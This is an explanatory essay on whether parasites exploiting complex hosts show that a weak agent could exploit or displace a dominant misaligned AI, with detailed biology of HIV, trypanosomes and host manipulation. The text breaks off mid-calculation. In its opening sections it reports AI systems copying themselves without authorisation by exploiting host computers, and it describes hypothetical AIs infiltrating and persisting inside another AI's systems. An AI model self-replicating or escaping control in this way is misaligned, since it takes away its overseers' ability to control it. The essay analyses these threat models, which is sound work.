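# Parasites and Hosts as an Analogy for Weak Agents Exploiting Strong AI

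## What is the argument from parasites, and what would it have to show?

Viruses, bacteria and worms live off animals far more complex than themselves. The argument from parasites is that, by analogy, a weak artificial intelligence (AI), or a group of humans, could exploit a much stronger AI and perhaps unseat it. Judging this argument takes a fair amount of biology, because the argument depends on how parasites succeed and on the limits of that success.

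HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, has a genome roughly 10,000 bases (the chemical letters of the genetic code) long, according to *Under the Radar*, a review of the infection by Tarrés-Freixas, Trinité and colleagues (2025). *Malignancy and viral infections in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives the number of genes as nine, which encode fifteen proteins. *The complete sequence of a human genome* reports 3,054,815,472 base pairs of nuclear DNA. Specialists still disagree about how many genes humans have. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) compared the three main catalogues and found 21,871 protein-coding genes listed in at least one, but only 19,268 accepted by all three. Even on the lower count, a person has more than two thousand times as many genes as the virus. Yet HIV infects and kills CD4 T cells, which coordinate the body's learned immune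 responses. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on the disease, puts deaths since the epidemic began at 44.2 million, within a range of 33.8 to 61.1 million (*Global HIV & AIDS statistics*, 2026).

### The terms

A parasite, in the broad sense, is an organism or virus that lives in or on another organism, its host, and gains at the host's expense. The word covers disease-causing microbes, which biologists often call pathogens, as well as tapeworms and fleas. Parasite and host are often in conflict over a trait or outcome that both affect, which Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, call a joint phenotype. For example, human genes fill red blood cells with haemoglobin to carry oxygen, while the genes of *Plasmodium*, the malaria parasite, use the same cells to make more *Plasmodium*.

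Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. It requires copying, differences that pass from one copy to the next, and some variants that do better than others because of those differences. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out, in connection with software, that it does not require living matter. It does not require foresight either. Viruses don't plan how to get past an immune system; the variants that the immune system happens to miss are the ones that leave descendants. When two species each evolve in response to changes in the other, biologists call it coevolution.

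In the AI case, an incumbent is a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects) that already holds power and defends it. A challenger is a later, weaker agent, usually an aligned AI, that tries to remove the incumbent from power.

### The argument in steps

1. Simple parasites exploit complex hosts throughout the living world.
2. So being more capable than another agent does not make an agent safe from it.
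3. A dominant AI would hold its position by being more capable than everyone else.
4. So a weaker agent might still exploit it, and perhaps bring it down.

*Hunting Superintelligence*, an unsigned post in the newsletter The Fight to Spread Life, makes a bolder version of this argument. It opens with an alligator that killed a woman in a canoe in Florida in 2025, then describes the larvae of *Epomis* beetles, which ambush and eat frogs. By the post's estimate, a larva has at most a million neurons and a frog around 15 million. It then draws tactical lessons: to strike fast, because time favours the more intelligent party; to catch the prey where it is poorly adapted, like a land animal at the water's edge; and to prefer simple methods that work without thought. It concludes that hunting a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would be easier than taming one. The evolutionary psychologist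 Geoffrey Miller offers a slower version in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, in which coevolution wears down an AI with fixed goals.

Step 1 is about as well established as anything in biology. Step 2 follows from it on a narrow reading, since HIV alone refutes the claim that the more capable party always comes away unharmed. But "safe" is ambiguous. HIV shows that people are not safe from infection, illness and death, but it doesn't show whether they could lose their position in the world to a virus. Step 4 needs the second kind of danger, and step 1 supplies evidence only of the first. The word "might" also leaves the probability open. Somebody who worried less about a dominant AI because weaker agents could undo it later would want to know how likely that was, which can't be estimated from a list of successful parasites.

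### The same premise as a warning

Other writers use the same biology to argue for worry about AI rather than hope. If simple things can exploit clever ones, an AI need not be smarter than humans to harm them. The mathematician Eric Weinstein made this point in an interview with Big Think, using the example of the mirror orchid. The orchid's lower petal resembles a female of the insect that pollinates it, so males try to mate with the petal and pollinate the plant, which provides no nectar. Flowers with a better likeness fool more males, so the insect's own perception selects for better lures, and the plant needs no brain. Weinstein imagined a dumb program refining its lures for humans in the same way, though he didn't see this as a threat to human existence.

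*Robot Evolution* extends the point to physical machines, which could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, particularly if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do. The most prominent recent version of the argument comes from the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. In a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can evolve, they argued that such systems might become dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the passage in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and disputes how near the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers.

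Both camps can be right about the premise, but one needs it to establish more than the other does. To see how much more, we have to examine what "less capable" and "exploit" mean.

### What "less capable" can mean

Parasites do not fit well on any single scale of capability. A parasite can be less capable than its host because it is simpler in structure, less intelligent, or slower to adapt, and it can be any one of these without the others. Discussions of AI, however, often assume what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model of intelligence, on which one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, along a single scale.

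HIV, with its nine genes, is plainly simpler in structure than its human host, but it can't be ranked as less intelligent because it has no ability to take in a situation and choose what to do about it. A dog is less intelligent than a person because it has some of that ability, but less than a person does.

The parasite, though weaker, adapts faster than its host. The enzyme that copies HIV's genome makes about 3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per base in each cycle of copying, and nothing in the virus proofreads the result. Across 10,000 bases, that comes to 0.3 mutations per cycle, or about one every three cycles. Tarrés-Freixas and colleagues estimate that hundreds of newly mutated viruses result each time a cell becomes infected. Most mutations presumably don't help the virus, but immune evasion (any means by which a parasite avoids, outlasts or disables the host's defences) takes only a few that do.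 A human keeps more or less the same inherited genes for life, and new combinations arise only once a generation.

That comparison is a little unfair to the host, because its immune system also adapts within a lifetime, learning to recognise particular attackers and remembering them. Whether the host is "slower to adapt" therefore depends on what is doing the adapting. The human species evolves far more slowly than HIV, but an individual's immune system comes much closer to keeping up, though HIV damages it directly by killing CD4 T cells. Human researchers also compete with the virus, with mixed results so far. In forty years they have not produced an effective vaccine, which Tarrés-Freixas and colleagues attribute to the virus's variability, but they have developed drugs that hold the infection in check.

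Queller and Strassmann generalize this by separating power, which decides a single contest, from evolvability, which is how readily a population produces and spreads useful new variants. Strength, weapons, barriers, information and complexity are all forms of power. Pathogens are usually more evolvable because they have larger populations, shorter generations and higher mutation rates. Hosts often have a compensating advantage in complexity, because a parasite has to get past all of a host's defences and a complex host can have many.

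The examples in *Hunting Superintelligence* also differ in this way. The alligator won through power, because it was strong, it was in the water, and the encounter was over quickly. HIV wins largely through evolvability, over many rounds. In both cases a less intelligent party beats a more intelligent one, but a challenger would learn quite different lessons from them, and evidence that one route works doesn't show that the other does.

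HIV is simpler and less intelligent than its host, but it adapts faster, and that speed explains much of its success. It is therefore a precedent for an AI challenger that is simpler and less intelligent than the incumbent but adapts faster, not for one that also adapts more slowly. Calling both challengers "weaker" in the AI argument hides this difference.

### Four outcomes

"Exploit" covers as wide a range. It helps to separate four outcomes, in rough order of difficulty.

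| Outcome | HIV and people | A challenger and an incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A protein on the virus binds to receptors on a CD4 T cell, and the virus fuses with the cell | It gains access to the incumbent's computers, supplies or decisions |
| Persisting | Viral DNA lies silent for years in resting cells, where neither drugs nor immune responses can clear it | It survives and goes on drawing on the incumbent's resources |
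| Doing serious harm | The loss of CD4 T cells leaves the person open to other infections and eventually to death | It destroys much of what the incumbent needs or values |
| Displacing | Has not happened | It removes the incumbent or takes over its position |

The order is only rough, because the alligator did serious harm without persisting, and many parasites persist for years while doing little damage. The one large gap is between the last two rows.

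A parasite that kills its host displaces that individual, but not the host's species. When a virus kills a person, other people carry on what that person was doing, and the virus takes over none of it. If the virus has not already spread to someone else, it dies too. Such a death therefore counts as serious harm rather than displacement. One death would be enough for displacement if the incumbent were a single system with no copies or successors. It is doubtful that an entrenched AI would leave itself that exposed, but the argument could succeed if it did.

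Parasites that steer their hosts are a harder case. *Toxoplasma gondii* makes rats less afraid of cats, which helps the parasite get into a cat, where it goes through the next stage of its life. Crickets that carry a hairworm jump into water, which helps the worm and drowns the cricket. In both cases, a much simpler organism controls a more complex one. But the parasite controls only one kind of act in the one animal it infects, and this control serves its own life cycle. Hairworms have not replaced crickets and could not, since they need crickets to live in.

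A measure from Queller and Strassmann makes the idea of partial success more exact. Take an outcome that two parties disagree about. Let z be where it actually ends up, and z₁ and z₂ the points that would suit each party best. If z lies between the two, the power of party 1 over the outcome is

P₁ = 1 − |z − z₁| / |z₂ − z₁|

so that 1 means party 1 gets exactly what suits it and 0 means party 2 does. Their example is a female fruit fly that would do best to mate again after 2 days, while her first mate would do best if she never did, which they set at 18 days. If she mates again after 4 days, her power is 7/8 and his is 1/8. He has lost by a wide margin, yet the extra two days may be worth a great deal to him and cost her rather little. Many parasites that persist seem to be in the male fly's position: they have some power over a few outcomes, and a stake large enough to make that worthwhile.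 Displacement would take power close to 1 over nearly everything the host controls.

### Why the argument needs the fourth

Suppose an aligned challenger gets into the incumbent's systems and persists there for a century on stolen computing time, as HIV persists in a resting cell. The incumbent still decides what happens to everyone else, so almost nothing has changed for the people living under it. Serious harm would count for more, since a challenger able to inflict it could perhaps win concessions by threatening to do so. But parasites do not bargain, so that argument would need support from outside biology. If the hope is that a misaligned AI's hold on power would not last, the argument has to show that someone could displace it.

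The warning requires less, because the third outcome is enough to show that a fairly dim AI could do people great damage, and biology has many examples of that outcome. Only the warning's extreme form, in which AI wipes out or replaces humanity, also requires the fourth outcome. Boudry attacks that form in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. If self-replicating AIs did escape human control, he would expect a continuing arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who defend against them, with no permanent victory for either side. He means this to reassure humans, but if the host is a misaligned AI, the same stalemate would leave that AI in power. Boudry allows one exception, the large animals that human ancestors drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but in that case the more intelligent party displaced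 the less intelligent one.

The standard examples of parasites don't show a simpler party removing a more complex one or taking over its position. Anyone who makes the argument from parasites therefore has to either find cases that do, or explain why a challenger that had managed to get in, persist and do harm could go on to remove or replace the more complex party, when parasites so seldom do this to their hosts.

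## How can a parasite with a few genes exploit an animal with thousands?

Parasites live off better-equipped animals in many ways. Some keep changing their appearance, some hide where the host's defences don't reach, some disrupt the host's internal signals, and a few change the host's behaviour. Most of these methods work against the immune system, so it helps to know how that system distinguishes an invader from the host's own body.

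### How a body recognises an invader

Vertebrates have two immune systems that work together. One of them, the innate immune system, detects microbes with a fixed set of receptors encoded directly in inherited genes. These receptors bind to kinds of molecule that microbes have and animals lack, such as parts of the bacterial cell wall. They also bind to long double-stranded RNA, which many viruses produce while copying themselves and healthy cells hardly produce. The response starts within hours of a receptor binding. The cell releases interferons, proteins that make neighbouring cells harder to infect, and white blood cells arrive to engulf the intruder. Humans have only ten Toll-like receptors, the best-known family, and the set of receptors changes no faster than the species evolves.

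The adaptive immune system makes receptors at random and multiplies the cells whose receptors bind something foreign. Each B cell, which produces antibodies, builds its own receptor gene by cutting and joining segments of DNA. A human B cell makes one half of the receptor, the heavy chain, by joining one of about 40 V segments to one of 23 D segments and one of 6 J segments, which allows 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The other half, the light chain, allows about 320. Since any heavy chain can pair with any light chain, roughly 150 segments yield about 1.8 million possible receptors. The cell also adds and removes bases at random where the segments join, which makes the number far larger.

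Most of these receptors never encounter a molecule they fit. When one does, its B cell divides, and within about a week thousands of descendants release the receptor into the blood as antibody. Other descendants stay in the lymph nodes and spleen and mutate their antibody genes at about one error per thousand bases per division, roughly a million times the normal rate for human DNA. The mutants compete for pieces of the invader and for signals from CD4 T cells. Those that bind more tightly get more of both and keep dividing, while the rest die.

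This is natural selection, and it takes days. Its mutation rate of one error per thousand bases is about thirty times HIV's rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Antibodies can't reach an invader that is already inside a cell, so the body also has killer T cells. The surface of nearly every cell displays fragments of the proteins the cell is making. A killer T cell that binds to a foreign fragment destroys the cell displaying it. After an infection, some B and T cells survive for years as memory cells, which makes the response to a second encounter with the same invader much faster.

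The adaptive immune system can recognize a wide range of molecular shapes, but it takes about a week to respond to a new one, and that response fits only the shape that triggered it.

### Changing coats

*Trypanosoma brucei* is a single-celled parasite that tsetse flies carry between mammals. It causes sleeping sickness in people and a wasting disease, nagana, in livestock. It has roughly 9,000 genes, which is more than a few, but it is the best example of how much a parasite can achieve by changing its appearance. It stays outside the host's cells, so antibodies can reach it throughout the infection.

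The antibodies meet a dense coat of more than ten million copies of one protein, the variant surface glycoprotein (VSG). Keneskhanova, McWilliam and colleagues (2025) report in *Genomic determinants of antigen expression hierarchy in African trypanosomes* that the parasite's genome contains roughly 2,500 VSG genes and that a cell uses one at a time. A VSG gene works only if it sits in one of about 15 sites near the ends of chromosomes, and only one of those sites is on. A cell changes its coat by turning on a different site or by copying a stored gene into the active one.

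The change of coat seems to be largely random. In laboratory strains, between one cell in 100,000 and one in 10 million switches each time the population doubles, and in some strains fresh from flies the rate may be as high as one in a hundred. So a population of millions contains some cells with an uncommon coat. As antibodies against the common coat build up, they clear the cells that carry it, and the others multiply. Trypanosomes can divide every six to seven hours, according to *Competition among variants is predictable and contributes to the antigenic variation dynamics*. Even at the slower rate, one cell could double 24 times in a week, producing nearly 17 million cells if none died. By the time the host has antibodies against the second coat, some cells have switched to a third.

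The parasite can also delay the immune attack by removing antibodies when they first appear and are still scarce. Fluid flowing over the swimming cell sweeps the antibodies, still attached to its coat, into a pocket at the rear, where the cell takes them in and digests them. *Targets of the human antibody response to the variant surface glycoprotein* describes how this defence fails once antibodies become plentiful.

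*Allele-specific assembly of a eukaryotic genome corrects apparent frameshifts* counted 2,872 VSG genes in one strain's archive and found only 433 of them, or 15%, fully functional. The rest are damaged copies and fragments. If the parasite used one coat a week, roughly as older textbooks described, 433 genes would last more than eight years, which is long enough for almost any infection.

Mugnier, Cross and Papavasiliou (2015), in *The in vivo dynamics of antigenic variation in Trypanosoma brucei*, found that the parasite goes through its coats much faster than that. They infected four mice with about five parasites each and sequenced the VSG messenger RNA in the blood at intervals for 30 days. They found 28 coats at a time on average, and 83 in one sample. A typical coat lasted about a week before the host cleared it, but around half of the coats present at any time never reached 1% of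 the population. Within a month, each mouse had been exposed to 65 to 135 coats, up to about a third of the parasite's intact VSG genes. One mouse lived past day 100, and its parasites were then using 97 coats, none of which had appeared early in the other three mice.

*Application of long read sequencing to determine expressed antigen diversity* later reported higher counts, with 449 coats across 20 mice and a median per sample of 27 on day 3, 82 on day 6 and 187 on day 10. The strain and the sequencing method differed from those of the 2015 study, so one can't treat the higher counts as a correction, but both studies show that an infection has more than one coat at a time.

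Both also sampled only blood, which misses most of the variety. In *Tissue spaces are reservoirs of antigenic diversity for Trypanosoma brucei*, Beaver, Keneskhanova and colleagues (2024) sampled the blood and six tissues of 12 infected mice. At any given time, about 87% of the coats in a mouse were only in the tissues. Of the coats found only in tissues on day 6, 74% appeared in the blood by day 10 or 14.

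The likely reason is that the host clears parasites from tissues more slowly than from blood. The first antibodies to appear, IgM, are bulky and pass poorly from blood into tissue, while the smaller IgG antibodies arrive some days later. When Beaver and colleagues infected mice that could make only IgM, the original coat lasted longer and the parasites had produced more new coats by day 14, in the blood as well as the tissues. Those mice lacked an enzyme that B cells also need to mutate their antibody genes, so the missing IgG may not be the only cause. The experiment still shows that parasites become more varied when they survive longer, whether in blood or tissue.

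At this rate the intact genes would run out. The damaged ones then become useful, because trypanosomes can combine pieces of two or more VSG genes into a new one, called a mosaic. In *DNA damage drives antigen diversification in Trypanosoma brucei*, Smith, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that newly made coats predominate late in mouse infections. In natural human infections, too, researchers have found coats whose genes were almost entirely missing from the genomes of parasites collected in the field around the same time.

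### Changing by mutation alone

HIV has only nine genes, too few to include an archive. It still changes its appearance effectively by copying itself inaccurately in very large numbers.

Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, gave five patients a drug that stopped the virus from making infectious particles and measured how fast the virus disappeared from their blood. The level before treatment had been steady, so production must have matched the rate of loss, which they put at about 10¹⁰ particles a day. Multiplying by the error rate gives

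Multiplying 10¹⁰ particles per day by 3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per base gives 3 × 10⁵ particles per day with a new error at any given base.

A base can change into any of three others, so a genome of 10,000 bases allows only 30,000 single mutations. In an untreated patient, each of these mutations turns up in an average of about 100,000 new virus particles a day.

That figure overstates the number of separate mutations, because the errors occur mostly when the virus enters a cell and copies its RNA into DNA, and all the particles that the cell then releases inherit them. It is more accurate to count newly infected cells, estimated at between 10⁷ and 10⁸ a day. Each particular mutation then arises independently between 100 and 1,000 times a day. Some kinds of error are much more common than others, and most particles never infect anything. Even allowing generously for this, if one change is enough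 to get past an antibody, a killer T cell or a drug, the patient almost certainly has a virus with that change already. A virus with several particular changes at once is far rarer, which is why doctors treat HIV with several drugs together.

By the time the immune system makes the relevant antibody, the virus population has already produced every single-letter change to its genome. The immune system can mutate its own genes faster than the virus can, but it has to start from what the virus looked like a week or more earlier.

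### Hiding

Modern drugs stop HIV from infecting new cells, which nearly stops the production of mutants, but they don't cure the infection. When a patient stops taking the drugs, the virus usually returns to the blood within one to four weeks, at much the same level as before (Schiffer, Mudd and colleagues, 2025, *Applications and limitations of the passenger hypothesis for HIV reservoir persistence*).

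It comes from cells infected earlier. After copying its RNA into DNA, HIV inserts the DNA into one of the cell's chromosomes (and when a virus does this in a cell that gives rise to eggs or sperm, the host's descendants can inherit it). In an active CD4 T cell, the cell's machinery reads the viral genes and makes new viruses, and the cell dies after about a day. A small share of infected cells enter a resting state before that happens. HIV needs certain host proteins to switch on its genes, and resting cells keep some of them out of the nucleus, so the virus falls silent. A silent virus makes no protein, so killer T cells have nothing to bind to. The drugs can't act on it either, because they block steps in the virus's life cycle, which has paused.

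Schiffer and colleagues estimate that most treated patients have between one million and 100 million of these cells, and cite another estimate that a given cell fully reactivates only about once in 14 years. But with so many cells, some are always reactivating, and one that reactivates after treatment stops can restart the infection.

Over the first seven years of treatment, the reservoir halves about every 44 months. Even if it kept shrinking at that rate, going from a million cells to one would take about 20 halvings, or 73 years, so most patients would need treatment for the rest of their lives.

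In fact the decay stops. McMyn, Varriale and colleagues studied 42 people who had taken the drugs for an average of 22 years in *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease* (2023). They stimulated resting CD4 T cells in the laboratory and counted how many produced virus that could replicate. If the reservoir had kept halving every 44 months, they would have found about 0.02 such cells per million. They found 0.62, slightly more than in people treated for under seven years. In their best-fitting model, the reservoir doubled every 23 years after the seventh year, though the data fit equally well with no change. A second method, which counts apparently intact viral DNA whether or not it can be reactivated, did show a continuing decline, but a slower one, with a half-life of nine years.

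The reservoir lasts because infected cells divide. Almost 80% of the viruses that grew in the laboratory had an outer-protein gene identical to that of another virus from the same blood sample. HIV makes too many errors when it copies itself to produce so many exact matches, but a dividing human cell copies its DNA, including the inserted viral DNA, with very few errors. *Selective decline of intact HIV reservoirs* supports this explanation. It found no sign that the virus had evolved in nine people treated for 20 years, and the virus would have evolved if it were still infecting new cells.

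The body can remember an infection for decades because memory T cells live a long time and occasionally divide. The same process preserves HIV inside the memory T cells it has infected. In *Profound reduction of HIV-1 reservoir cells over 3 decades of antiretroviral therapy*, Vela, Carrere and colleagues (2024) followed twins who acquired the virus around birth and began treatment at ten weeks. Over 28 years, though, the frequency of intact viral DNA in the twins' cells fell by a factor of between 4,000 and 13,000. Data from only two people is limited evidence, but it suggests that the stability of the reservoir of infected cells depends on when treatment starts and isn't a fixed property of the virus.

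### Jamming and mimicry

Poxviruses, the family that includes the smallpox virus, have around 200 genes, and one of them encodes a small protein that can disable a host defense. That defense is an enzyme called protein kinase R (PKR), part of the innate immune system. When PKR binds the double-stranded RNA that viruses produce, it attaches a phosphate group to eIF2α, a protein the cell needs to start making proteins. The phosphate stops eIF2α from working, so protein production shuts down. This harms the cell, but it also stops the virus, which has no protein-making machinery of its own.

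The poxvirus protein K3L resembles the part of eIF2α that PKR binds. It has only 88 amino acids, while eIF2α has a little over 300. K3L takes eIF2α's place on PKR, so PKR doesn't attach a phosphate to eIF2α, and the cell keeps making proteins, including the virus's.

A host can usually respond to a parasite's protein by evolving a receptor that no longer binds it. This is harder when the protein is a mimic like K3L, because PKR must still bind eIF2α, the protein that K3L resembles. Changing eIF2α to end the resemblance is about as hard, because every cell depends on it and several other parts of the cell have to fit it. It has changed very little between yeast and humans. Queller and Strassmann point out that mimics are generally difficult to counter when the host factor they exploit is hard to change. Some bacteria also exploit this difficulty. They make a protein that resembles part of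 a Toll-like receptor and dampens inflammation by competing for the molecule that the real receptor binds.

The same logic applies between whole animals. Some predatory fireflies imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. A male that ignored all flashes would be safe from them but would leave no offspring.

A host can evolve defenses against a mimic, though it is hard. Elde, Child and colleagues (2009), in *Protein kinase R reveals an evolutionary model for defeating viral mimicry*, compared PKR across primates and found that it had evolved unusually fast, including near where it binds eIF2α. Some primates' versions resist K3L and others don't. PKR can apparently change at points that matter for binding the mimic but not for binding eIF2α. The host has few such changes available, and a closer imitation leaves it fewer. K3L also evolves quickly, so an advantage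 on either side may not last.

### Steering behaviour

Caterpillars of the spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*, formerly called the gypsy moth) usually feed high in trees at night and come down to hide from birds by day. Those infected with a certain baculovirus, a type of insect virus, climb up and stay there. They die near the top, their bodies liquefy, and virus particles drip onto the leaves below, where other caterpillars eat them.

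The virus has around 160 genes, and one of them, *egt*, seemed a likely cause. It encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. A caterpillar stops feeding when it prepares to moult. One that doesn't moult keeps eating and growing, which gives the virus more tissue to multiply in.

Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) tested the connection in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*. They infected caterpillars with virus that either had a working *egt* gene or lacked one, kept them in tall containers and recorded how high each was when it died. Caterpillars infected with the natural virus died high up, and those infected with virus lacking the gene died lower down. Restoring the gene to the virus produced high deaths again, which rules out some other difference between the viruses as the explanation. "Extended phenotype" is Richard Dawkins's term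 for an effect that genes have outside the body that carries them, here on the behaviour of the caterpillar.

It is less clear how directly the gene controls climbing. In *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015) studied a related virus in two other species. Cabbage looper caterpillars climbed before death whether or not the virus had *egt*. In beet armyworms the gene did make a difference, but apparently by delaying death and moulting long enough for the caterpillars to climb. So *egt* probably doesn't trigger climbing in general, and some baculoviruses must cause it in another way. In the spongy moth, though, one viral gene clearly affects where an infected caterpillar dies.

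*Toxoplasma gondii* is far more famous for manipulating its host, but the case that it does so is weaker. The parasite reproduces sexually only in cats. In *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald found that infected rats lost their normal aversion to the smell of cats, and that some even seemed drawn to it. This would help the parasite get into a cat, so natural selection is a plausible explanation. Queller and Strassmann list the case among the classic examples of manipulation.

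However, the effect is an adaptation only if it evolved because it helped the parasite reach cats. A brain infection could easily make an animal careless without any such history, and there is reason to suspect that this is what happens. Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013), in *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, questioned whether the altered behaviour leads cats to catch more infected rodents. They also pointed out that the parasite can spread from mother to offspring and through animals that eat infected meat, among other ways, so it depends less on cats than the adaptive explanation implies.

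*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi et al., 2020) reports that infected mice became less anxious in general, explored more, and lost some of their fear of predators other than cats. The change was greater in mice with more brain inflammation. One would expect a mechanism aimed at cats to have a more selective effect.

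In a field study in Kenya, Gering, Laubach and colleagues (2021) found that infected hyena cubs approached lions more closely than uninfected cubs did, and that lions killed them more often. Lions are cats, so this seems to fit the adaptive account. But the researchers could only observe which cubs were infected, and a general loss of caution would produce the same pattern. That general loss of caution could still be an adaptation, because natural selection could favour a parasite that made its hosts reckless towards everything if cats caused enough of the resulting deaths.

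*Toxoplasma* is good evidence that a simple parasite can change a complex animal's behaviour, but so far it is rather poor evidence that the parasite steers the animal in any precise sense. A counterpart to *egt* would be a parasite gene whose removal lets the infection proceed normally but leaves the host's fear of cats intact. Finding one would go a long way towards settling the question, but nobody has convincingly done so.

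### Borrowed machinery

A virus with nine genes can exploit an animal with 20,000 by using the animal's own abilities. HIV relies on the host cell to read its genes and build its proteins. During treatment, it also relies on memory cells to copy its DNA when they divide. K3L works because PKR already has a site shaped to fit eIF2α. The *egt* enzyme exploits a hormone that the caterpillar already uses to control its feeding and growth. In each case, the host supplies nearly all the complexity, and the parasite adds a small part that changes what the rest does.

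Trypanosomes fit this description less well, since they supply both the coats and the means of switching them. They exploit the precision of the adaptive immune system. An antibody that binds one coat doesn't bind the others, so when the host clears the most common type, it makes room for the rarer ones.

None of these parasites needs anything like a model of its host. The virus that makes caterpillars climb trees and die there has an enzyme that acts on one hormone, and natural selection kept the enzyme because caterpillars infected with that version of the virus passed on more of it. Selection depends only on a variant's results, so it can produce a parasite that exploits a weak point in its host without representing how the host works. This takes a great many attempts, which an organism that makes ten billion copies of itself a day can easily produce.

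Complex hosts offer many such weak points, but most parasites can exploit them only in certain hosts, and sometimes only in certain tissues. K3L is useless against a PKR that doesn't bind it, and *egt* would do nothing in an animal without the hormone. HIV, with its nine genes, can copy itself only inside a working human cell.

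## Why have hosts not evolved their way free of parasites?

Hosts can evolve to escape a parasite, as the primates whose PKR resists K3L have done. Vertebrates have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve similar changes, so it is surprising that so many weak points remain.

Some of the weaknesses that parasites exploit, such as the dependence on eIF2α, are very hard to remove. But hosts remain vulnerable mainly because parasites evolve too. When a defence spreads through a host species, the parasites it doesn't stop leave more descendants, and before long they may make up most of the parasite population. Biologists have modelled this process since the 1950s. More recently, they have found traces of it in pond mud and watched it happen in the laboratory.

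### The Red Queen

The usual name for the process comes from "A New Evolutionary Law", a paper about fossils that the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published in *Evolutionary Theory* in 1973. He used the geological lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He concluded that within any one kind of organism, such as ammonites or mammals, a group's risk of dying out did not depend on how long it had lasted.

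If N₀ species exist at the start and they die out at a constant rate δ, the number left after t million years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/δ million years. With δ at 0.1 per million years, for instance, half the species disappear in about 7 million years and half of the remainder in the next 7. A species that has lasted 20 million years is then exactly as likely to die out in the next million as one that has only just appeared.

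That is odd, because natural selection ought to make an old lineage better suited to its surroundings than a young one, and so less likely to go extinct. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. Whatever one species gains, others lose, so they all keep changing and none gets any safer. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that people in her country have to run as fast as they can just to stay in place.

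The law has had a mixed reception. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, note that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence for it. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple evolutionary game among three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. This is a serious objection to the Red Queen as an account of whole ecosystems, but it has less force when the account is limited to parasites and hosts. Brockhurst and colleagues point out that competitors tend to evolve apart, which weakens their conflict. For example, two bird species that eat the same seeds may come to prefer different ones. A parasite can't evolve away from its host in this way, because it lives on the host.

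Many biologists use "Red Queen dynamics" to mean that both sides of a conflict keep adapting without either gaining a lasting advantage. This is narrower than what Van Valen had in mind.

### Arms races and cycles

The camellia protects its seeds with a thick fruit wall, and the camellia weevil bores through the wall with a long snout. A thicker wall helps the plant and a longer snout helps the weevil, so natural selection pushes each trait in one direction. In this kind of arms race, new variants permanently replace old ones.

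An arms race can't go on forever, because thick walls and long snouts take a lot of resources to grow. The two sides may settle at a balance, or one may die out. These traits may also come to use so many resources that both sides scale them back for a while and then start again.

Other contests depend on fit rather than size. Dieter Ebert, a biologist at the University of Basel, compared them to locks and keys in a lecture reported by STIAS, a South African research institute. A parasite needs the right key for its host's lock, so it can't infect a host with a different lock. After many generations an old lock may become useful again, because the parasites with its key have died out. Types of host and parasite then come and go in cycles.

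In an arms race, a host could in principle escape its parasite by getting so far ahead that the parasite can't catch up. In a cycle, no type of host is ahead in that sense, because each type defends well against only some parasites.

Paplauskas (2025) explains in *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* that whether hosts and parasites evolve in an arms race or in cycles depends largely on the genetics of infection. An arms race tends to occur when a single type of parasite can infect many types of host and a single type of host can resist many types of parasite, as with flax and the rust fungus that attacks it. Cycles are more likely when each type of parasite can infect only one type of host.

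Real pairs of species often show both arms races and cycles. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage phi-2 (a virus that infects bacteria) escalate against each other in nutrient-rich laboratory broth but go through cycles in soil. Brockhurst and colleagues think the difference arises because resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more where nutrients are scarce. Even in broth, a long arms race eventually gave way to cycles as the fitness losses mounted.

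### Why it is bad to be common

The standard model of the cycles is the matching-alleles model, in which a parasite can infect a host only if its allele, or version of a gene, matches the host's. The model is based on mimicry, since a parasite that passes for part of one type of host will look foreign to another.

Suppose 80% of the hosts are type A and 20% are type B. Parasites of type a infect only A, and parasites of type b infect only B. Every host meets one random parasite per generation. A parasite that meets the wrong type of host dies without offspring, and an infected host leaves half as many offspring as a healthy one.

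Start with equal numbers of the two parasites. Half of the A hosts and half of the B hosts become infected, so for the moment neither type has an advantage. But the parasites do very differently from each other. A type a parasite finds a suitable host 80% of the time and a type b parasite only 20% of the time, so in the next generation the share of type a is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

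Now an A host has an 80% chance of infection and a B host a 20% chance. If a healthy host leaves 1 unit of offspring and infection halves that, an A host leaves 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 on average and a B host leaves 0.9. Type A hasn't changed, but it now does worse than B because it was common, which made the parasites that match it common too.

In the generation after that, the share of A hosts is

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73

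Repeating the two calculations gives the following.

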